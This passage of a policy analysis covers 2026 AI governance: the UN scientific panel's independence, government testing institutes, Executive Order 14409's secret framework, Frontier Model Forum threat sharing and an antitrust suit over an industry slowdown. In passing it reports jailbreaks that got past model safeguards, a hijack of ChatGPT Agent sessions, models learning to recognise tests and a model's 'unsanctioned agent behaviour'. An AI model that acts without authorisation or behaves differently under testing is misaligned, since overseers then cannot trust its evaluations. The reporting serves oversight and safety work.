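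A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raised four objections to it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth) but gave no amounts or conditions. It published no declarations of its members' interests. Its members affirmed "broad consensus" without saying where they had disagreed, although their mandate is to document both agreement and disagreement. The members also warned against relying on AI companies' safety assessments of their own systems, but relied heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from those companies or groups close to them.

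Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed it. Oweke explains that some of the gaps come from the resolution, which left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. The panel's 40 members, who met mostly by video, had three months to write those rules and produce a report. They will have less of an excuse for gaps when the first full annual report comes out in 2027. At a minimum, readers will need to know how the panel settles disagreements. The International AI Safety Report team has had a written process for this since 2024.

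### What governments did with it in Geneva

The panel presented its findings on July 6, the first day of the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Officials had had five days to read them. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

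UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities for the work ahead: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. The outcome of the two-day meeting was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to CADE, the summary's recurring themes were closing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, building skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and working together.

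These themes resemble the panel's findings, but governments would probably have said much the same in Geneva without the panel, because they had put building their own capacity first in their submissions before the meeting. The report gave them a common starting point and possibly better arguments, but a co-chairs' summary does not bind governments. More than 500 of the written submissions called for the process to continue, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*.

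The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, should be a better test. The panel has promised to take the outcomes of the Geneva meeting into account and says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". If governments ask for a brief on a particular problem and use it at home, that will be much easier to trace than general agreement on themes. Such requests would also give governments some of the influence over the panel's work that rich countries resisted in 2025.

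### Comparison with the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the obvious model for both projects, but both differ from it in a similar way. Governments help decide which questions the IPCC examines, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists remain responsible for the evidence and the underlying reports.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
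|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Six to seven years per cycle | About a year, with shorter updates in between | A year per report; three months for the first, preliminary one |
| Who settles the wording | Scientists for the main report, governments for the summary | The chair | The 40 members, by "broad consensus" |
| What governments do | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary, write the procedures | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and receive the report |
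| Conflicts of interest | A standing committee reviews confidential disclosures | The rules call for openness about contributors' interests | No published declarations of members' interests with the first report |

Line-by-line approval is slow and sometimes contentious. Oweke writes that it has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and Tucker and colleagues consider the summary the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence, because the governments that approve it have interests in what it says. But approval has a great advantage, because a government that has accepted a sentence in front of all the others will find it awkward to dispute it when negotiations start. No government has had to accept any finding in the AI reports, not even Britain or India, whose ministers praised the 2026 edition warmly in their forewords.

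The strongest reason not to copy the IPCC is that it is slow. If governments at Bletchley had started a cycle as long as the IPCC's, they would be waiting for the result until about 2030. The equivalent body for biodiversity, whose summaries governments also approve, takes about three years, which is still too slow for a subject where even a yearly report has needed updates. Approval by consensus would also give the United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers, the power to delay or weaken any sentence about the companies they host.

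In the terms Cash and colleagues used for environmental advice, the AI reports have gained relevance by arriving in time but given up some legitimacy with governments that had no say in the text. That trade seems right for the International AI Safety Report, because officials mainly use it to learn what has changed since last year. It is less clearly right for the UN panel, which governments created partly to give a say to countries that have none elsewhere. Those countries may not be satisfied for long with a text they only receive.

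### Whether to act before the evidence is in

Both reports start from what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel puts more weight on the danger of acting too late. Guterres went further when he launched its report, telling governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). In his view, governments and citizens would lose influence over the result if AI kept developing without common rules.

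The best argument for waiting to regulate is that early rules tend to target the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A rule that identified dangerous models by the computing power used in that initial training would have seemed sensible a few years ago, but would now miss much of the progress. Laws are also hard to withdraw once companies and regulators have adapted to them. The UN panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from company frameworks to binding laws, and found little evidence of how well they work in practice.

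In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. It reversed the order after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues also warn that a report that dismisses existing rules as unfit for frontier models risks pushing governments towards hasty interventions of this sort, which rest on officials' discretion instead of a process set out in law. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI later limited an early preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request before releasing it to the public on July 9.

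Those who want to act early can reply that waiting may not produce better evidence. If models are getting better at recognising tests, next year's results could be less informative than this year's. Some steps are also irreversible, since nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Companies have already acted without waiting for a biological attack to give them proof. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

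The case for acting early is stronger for dangers where a mistake cannot be undone than for harms that build up slowly and leave time to correct a bad rule.

The June episode supports both sides. The order was hasty, but a government with no settled procedure will improvise when something alarms it, and agreeing on a procedure in advance is itself a form of early action. In an "if-then" commitment, for example, a developer decides now what it will do if tests show a particular ability. Rules that produce evidence, such as requiring incident reports or access for outside testers, also look reasonable on either view because they shorten the wait for evidence.

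The Fudan University commentary argues that governments should neither wait until problems are fully exposed nor act hastily without common evidence. Few people would disagree, but this does not help an official who must decide within days how to respond to worrying test results. The UN panel notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. If they wait for evidence, they depend on others to produce it.

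### Citation and influence

People use these reports, but it is hard to find a decision that changed because of them. The UN panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the evidence dilemma, but Bengio leads both groups, so the citation is weak evidence that the idea has spread. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page summarises the report for Australian readers and names the country's nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. The British and Indian forewords show that ministers wanted to be associated with it. None of these is a law, a national strategy or a parliamentary paper, and none shows that officials read beyond the executive summary. The first edition was ready in time for the Paris summit, but the summit's final statement did not mention it.

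Similar wording in a law would not show that the report influenced it either. Bengio and colleagues record that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of companies' safety frameworks into legal requirements. But Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, before the first International AI Safety Report. A legislator who requires one may have taken the idea from the report, the companies or METR, and the text of the law will look the same in each case.

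Counting citations can also miss influence. Members of the country panel are supposed to share and promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page that lists them. Canada's nominee, Mona Nemer, is the government's chief science adviser, and if she changes a minister's mind in conversation, citation counts won't show it. The best evidence would come from inside governments, either from drafts of a rule written before and after a briefing or from officials who will say which finding made them change a number.

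In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that he did not expect treaties to come out of the New Delhi summit, and that "international coordination can be informal". He may be right, but informal coordination leaves few records, so it would be hard to tell whether a report had helped governments to agree or they had ignored it.

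## Government institutes that test AI models before release

Bengio's writers and the UN panel work mostly from published research by others. Government testing institutes can also examine unreleased models if the developers let them. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, and a smaller American body inside NIST. Neither can order a company to hand over a model, so their work depends on the goodwill of developers. In September 2026, AISI learned that this work also depends on the goodwill of the White House.

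### What the agreements provide

The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes them as memorandums of understanding, which have no legal force. The agreements gave the institute access to new models before and after release, so it could measure what the models could do and look for ways to reduce the risks. The American institute planned to work with AISI on feedback to the two companies. AISI had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June.

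The American body has changed its name twice since then. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the new name dropped the word "safety" but the main duties hardly changed. The centre would still make voluntary agreements, test models and act as industry's contact in government. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

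In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating its earlier ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It said it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The agreements allow testing before and after release, joint research, and work in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

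Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses to answer questions such as how to make a nerve agent. Testers use these versions to measure abilities that a criminal could exploit by getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. They can also test a model with its safeguards on to measure how hard they are to get past. Tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking need a classified setting.

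Companies benefit from this arrangement because experts test their products and the government is less likely to be surprised by them. OpenAI valued the arrangement enough to call in June 2026 for CAISI to have more money and responsibilities. But a company that asks for a particular tester probably expects that tester to treat it reasonably, so its support is weak evidence that the tests are strict.

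### What the testers measure and what they publish

In October 2026 the American data company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from its partnership with CAISSI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Experts chose the questions and reviewers with doctorates checked them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly.

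More worryingly, models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could serve a harmful purpose, and they were no more likely to refuse when they rated the risk high and the benefit low. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them and inflate their scores.

To judge whether a model could help a novice make something dangerous, testers need to estimate "uplift", the help a person gets from a model beyond what they could already do. A high score on a chemistry quiz doesn't show this. The direct way to measure it is to give one group the model, give a similar group only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare what they achieve. This is slow and expensive, and the tasks must be safe enough to set for volunteers. On November 24, CAISSI released a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating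 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's preferred abbreviation for super intelligence.

The British and American institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. They tested the model's skills in biology, hacking and software development, as well as the strength of its safeguards, and compared it with earlier models. The American testers tried publicly known ways of getting round the safeguards, and most of them worked. Anthropic received the first findings before it released the model, and the institutes made them public about four weeks after the release.

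AISI has since also published pooled results from two years of testing, in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. Models succeeded at under 9 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and around 50 percent by 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025 was also the first time a model completed an expert-level hacking task, which would need up to ten years' experience. The length of some hacking tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months.

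AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests, rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

Figures like these are useful to ministers, who mostly need to know how fast the technology is changing. They are less useful to a hospital choosing between two models, because they describe the field as a whole and safeguards vary between companies. The developers get much more detail, including the methods that broke their safeguards. There is a good reason to keep those methods private until the company has fixed the problem, but it doesn't apply to reporting that one company's safeguards are weaker than another's.

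### Publication stops in Washington

In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put a new executive order into effect. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, CAISI kept testing models for the government. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted testing to give more weight to security concerns. Other officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could delay new products.

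In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days into the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that CAISI's announcement of the May agreements was no longer on the Commerce Department's website a week after its release. People familiar with the matter later said that the White House had ordered the removal.

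The next director left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In November two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Critics fear that a politically supervised centre might soften its findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

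For people outside government, the critics have the stronger argument, because a finding that a White House office can soften is worth less even when the office hasn't softened it. CAISI has still published work on methods, such as the uplift guide, but researchers can no longer check its results on particular models or build on them. The main advantage of a civilian agency over the security agencies was that it could publish.

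### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after calling off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Under the order, the government therefore sees a powerful model first, followed by selected defenders, who can repair their systems before attackers have anything similar.

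Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The agencies, led by the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA, also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" within those 60 days. The director of the NSA decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting other officials.

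The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. These partners might include operators of power grids, hospitals or banks. Public release may come later, although many news reports loosely describe the period as 30 days before release.

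Section 3 rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline to take part and still release its model.

The order's threshold is based only on hacking skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall below it. The order lists NIST among the agencies to consult but does not mention CAISI, which already had agreements with the main developers and had tested dozens of their models.

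How voluntary the scheme is depends on what a company expects to happen if it refuses. A developer that had watched the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models in June had a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the order says about licences. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, which seems a fair description of the pressure on companies. Unlike a real licensing system, though, the scheme gives outsiders no published criteria and no right of appeal.

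### A framework outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and threshold, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that it does not do the same for the framework. On August 4 officials went through the text with invited companies. Those companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

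Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted anonymously. The framework covers closed models, which run on the developer's own systems, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. The models must stay in high-security storage during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them. Various officials take part, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the tests more accurate but leaves less time to fix the problems they reveal.

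The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This spares small developers and academics considerable trouble, but it also exempts models that developers cannot recall once released.

Critics quickly objected to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and argued that a country can't regulate its most important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government might need to withhold some parts. But it argues that the public must be able to see the standards, that rules known only to the largest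 companies put smaller ones at a disadvantage, and that Congress cannot write sensible laws on frontier models without knowing how the administration already reviews them.

The campaign group Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request on August 7 and sued four federal bodies on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group supports rigorous testing but contends that the executive branch is now choosing which products companies may release and which customers get them, without a law authorizing it to do so. It also accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to play companies off against one another.

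The White House replied that parts of the process have to stay secret. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* added that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

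In September the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the request, but on October 30 it refused to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of these records, which lists a seven-page framework dated July 31, a draft of an executive order on AI security from May, and 28 messages to AI labs naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The first message is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so the government was approving partners for early access before it had finished writing the rules.

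Officials withheld all seven pages of the framework partly on national security grounds, and the messages partly to keep companies' customer lists confidential. The second reason is easy to accept, since a published list would show thieves where to find an unreleased model. It is harder to see why releasing even one paragraph of a framework that many companies have read would endanger the country. A judge could still order the government to disclose some of the framework.

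### Britain loses its access and gets it back

The framework soon affected the British testers too. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, for approved partners only. It had not given AISI access beforehand, although it had given access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. AISI had tested Mythos 5 in April and had recently published findings about that model's "unsanctioned agent behaviour", meaning actions nobody had authorised.

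Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the restriction applied to every organisation outside the United States. He stressed that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that the institute's relationships with developers let it test the models that mark "industry-wide capability jumps".

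A fuller explanation came three weeks later, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two more GPT-6 models on September 22. Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked both companies not to give their new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior American official said that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard.

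The White House wanted to review the models and make sure its own systems were secure before it let partners see them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If a model can find unknown security flaws in government software, each extra copy shared before those flaws are fixed adds some risk of theft or misuse, even when the copy goes to an ally. The developers are American companies, and the US government would get much of the blame if something went wrong.

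Britain replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can handle them alone. AISI had the better-funded team and three years of experience. A second group of testers often finds faults that the first group missed, and it is safer to find them before release. If the American review ends shortly before launch, the British may be unable to test the model until after its release.

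On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Developers could again give Britain early access without falling out with the White House, according to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

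Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quotes him warning that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had reason to be careful, since AISI had lost its access because of an informal request and regained it through conversations. AISI had done nothing wrong to cause the loss, and its agreements could not have prevented it. Two days after the Telegraph's story, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

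Britain's skilled testers still gave it something to bargain with, since both the companies and the American agencies benefit from their work. A US government that wanted only American tests would have to pay for more of them. Britain's position depends on AISI staying better at testing than the alternatives, which is a reasonable basis for a partnership but gives less protection than a treaty or a law. British law could require a test before a company sells a model in the UK, but it couldn't make a company hand over a model sold only to Americans, as Mythos 5.1 was.

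### Tests that several governments run together

Governments also compare methods through a network whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done.

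The first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested whether separate teams get the same results from the same model. Testers from the US, the UK and Singapore examined Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, multilingual ability and its tendency to invent answers about a text it was given. They found that small differences in method, or in how each team set up the model, could change the results. If two countries disagree about how safe a model is, the cause may therefore be a difference in their tests.

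In a second exercise in early 2025, members translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and used them to test two open models. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past the safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The members also compared marking by human reviewers with marking by a second AI model, whose marks were more reliable in some cases than in others. The reliability of machine marking matters because most testing now depends on it, and few institutes employ reviewers who speak languages such as Telugu.

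In 2025 the members also tested agents, AI systems that use software on their own to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on agents that leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and the UK led the work on hacking. The members borrowed tasks from public benchmarks and ran them on a mix of open and closed models. Because the methods were new, the members concentrated on how to run such tests and did not rank the models.

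The network has since agreed on some common principles for evaluation, which help members with small teams, such as Kenya, judge whether they can trust another member's results. But the joint exercises mostly used models that anyone could download or that were already on sale. The network shares methods and has no right of access to unreleased models, so membership did not help Britain in September, even though the country that had asked companies to hold back was also a member.

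### Whether a result has changed a release or a rule

The clearest examples of this exchange are flaws that the institutes found and companies then fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the US institute, CAISI, had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for misleading the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. The UK institute, AISI, sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic published a similar account, which said that attacks by the institutes' testers had led it to restructure part of its safeguards.

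These accounts come from the companies, which had strong reasons to present the partnership as a success and could choose which episodes to describe. They are still good evidence, because they describe a specific finding and a specific change, and a company gains little by inventing a security flaw in its own product. The 40-fold rise in the time needed to find a jailbreak is weaker evidence, because developers also had their own testers and commercial reasons to improve, and nobody can tell how much of the rise came from AISI's reports.

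Releases that a developer delayed or cancelled because of an institute's test are much harder to find. The June export directive stopped two Anthropic models, but the government has not published a test result that explains it. The 28 messages to AI labs show that officials influenced who got a covered model first, though the messages may reflect each customer's standing more than any test result.

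Models with strong hacking skills, above all Anthropic's Mythos, moved the administration away from its hands-off approach to regulation and towards the June order. It is not known whether CAISI's measurements contributed, because its reports to other agencies are not public. Developers also published hacking results, which would have alarmed officials even without CAISI's tests. The order then gave the decision about covered models to a different agency, which would be surprising if CAISI's tests had persuaded officials.

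The American AI Security Act, which members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

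Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews. The administration prefers to rely on the companies. In September the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors assess safety. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will have a new chance to set binding limits when they take over Congress in 2027, possibly with some Republican help, though Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Unless the Gottheimer bill passes in the last weeks of this Congress, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

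## How companies share threats and incidents: the Frontier Model Forum and reports to government

Government testers mostly see a model around the time of its release. Companies discover many dangers later, when their staff notice a new way around the model's safeguards or catch someone trying to steal the model. Rival companies probably face the same threats. Six American developers share this information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, which they fund and oversee.

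### Six members and an agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a non-profit with the same legal form as American trade associations. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it, a board of their representatives oversees its director, Chris Meserole, and it does not lobby. To join, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, the company must also publish guidelines for assessing the risks, hold safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release, and help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

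In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year with members' experts and lawyers working out what competing companies could share, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The agreement covers flaws, threats and "capabilities of concern". Flaws include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or tamper with it, and companies can share the suspects' identities and methods. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously. The agreement would not cover a biased hiring tool, even if it did serious damage.

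Suppose testers at one member company find a prompt that makes its model explain how to spread a pathogen. This counts as a flaw, so they can send it confidentially to the people who build safeguards at the other five companies. Those people try the prompt on their own models, train the models to refuse it and add it to later tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security, such as planning for incidents or improving systems that detect misuse. The companies may not use the prompt to improve their products in general. These limits protect the sender's trade secrets and keep the conversation away from prices and product plans.

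Before the agreement, the Forum had tried this on a small scale by arranging for researchers at other firms to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. This helped only modestly, since the material was going to be published anyway. The agreement matters more for findings that no company would publish.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

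The Frontier Model Forum described the first year in its February 2026 *Progress Update*. It said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or hacking that a student or a criminal might ask. It planned to let in other frontier developers on a trial basis, build channels with governments, and distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish.

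The update doesn't include the number of items shared, an example of a flaw that a warning helped to fix, or the time between a warning and a repair. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had called the details of how members use the agreement "unclear", and they still are. Some secrecy is unavoidable because attackers could use a published jailbreak. But the Forum could publish how many warnings members sent each quarter and how many led to a change without revealing the warnings themselves. Members would have to let someone outside check the figures, since they pay for the Forum and have an incentive to make it look useful.

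Members also decide which warnings to share with outsiders, such as a hospital that runs a member's model or a small developer whose own model has the same flaw.

### Sharing evidence of copying

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also begun using the Forum for a more commercial purpose, detecting "adversarial distillation", according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which gives the student many of the teacher's abilities at much lower cost. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but American companies object when others do it to theirs in bulk, against their terms of service. Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of this in February 2026, and OpenAI had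 made similar allegations against DeepSeek.

Meserole (2026) made the safety argument to a House subcommittee in June. The testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, says that copying transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, and that criminals can use the copy without restraint once it is released openly. The companies also stand to lose a lot of money, because many of the Chinese models are cheaper than theirs or free. The three companies that pool records of suspicious customers are trying both to keep dangerous skills from criminals and to protect their sales, so this part of the Forum's work is hard to judge from outside.

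The mixture also creates legal problems. Members may have to share large amounts of user data, or information that bears on prices, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The think tank wants the government to update its legal advice and speed up work on its own channel. In July 2025 the administration proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where AI companies could exchange warnings with one another and with federal agencies. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the cyber defence agency, said the centre had no timeline. Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be quicker than building new ones. He has an interest in that view because he runs an existing channel, but the delay to the government's centre supports his point about speed.

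### Where cooperation starts to look like collusion

American competition law, chiefly the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as always illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

The antitrust risk of sharing warnings about attacks is fairly low. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats, such as the recognisable traces of an attack and the defences against it, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information differs from prices, costs, customers, output or strategic plans. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors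 but, according to a Justice Department footnote, did not withdraw the 2014 statement. They have since been looking for a replacement for the guidelines, and opened a public inquiry in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal guide for companies, applies the same reasoning to AI. Sharing information about malicious users, model vulnerabilities, incidents or defensive techniques is much the same as what the 2014 statement allowed. Companies run a greater antitrust risk when they discuss release dates, spending on training, conditions for deployment, technical standards or what their models can do. The last item is a problem for the Forum, because its third category of shared information is about what models can do. A company that warns others its model has begun to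 help with nerve agents also reveals to rivals how advanced the model is. The Forum's limits on how members use shared information help, but an engineer cannot easily forget that information when discussing next year's plans.

Any company may slow down its own work, but it is legally risky for several to agree to slow down together, because customers lose the better products that competition would have produced.

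### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities until safety research caught up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

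The plaintiffs argue that the executives made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. They trace it to a July statement in which senior employees of several leading companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called for government support (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but they consider safety each company's own responsibility and a pact a way to avoid it.

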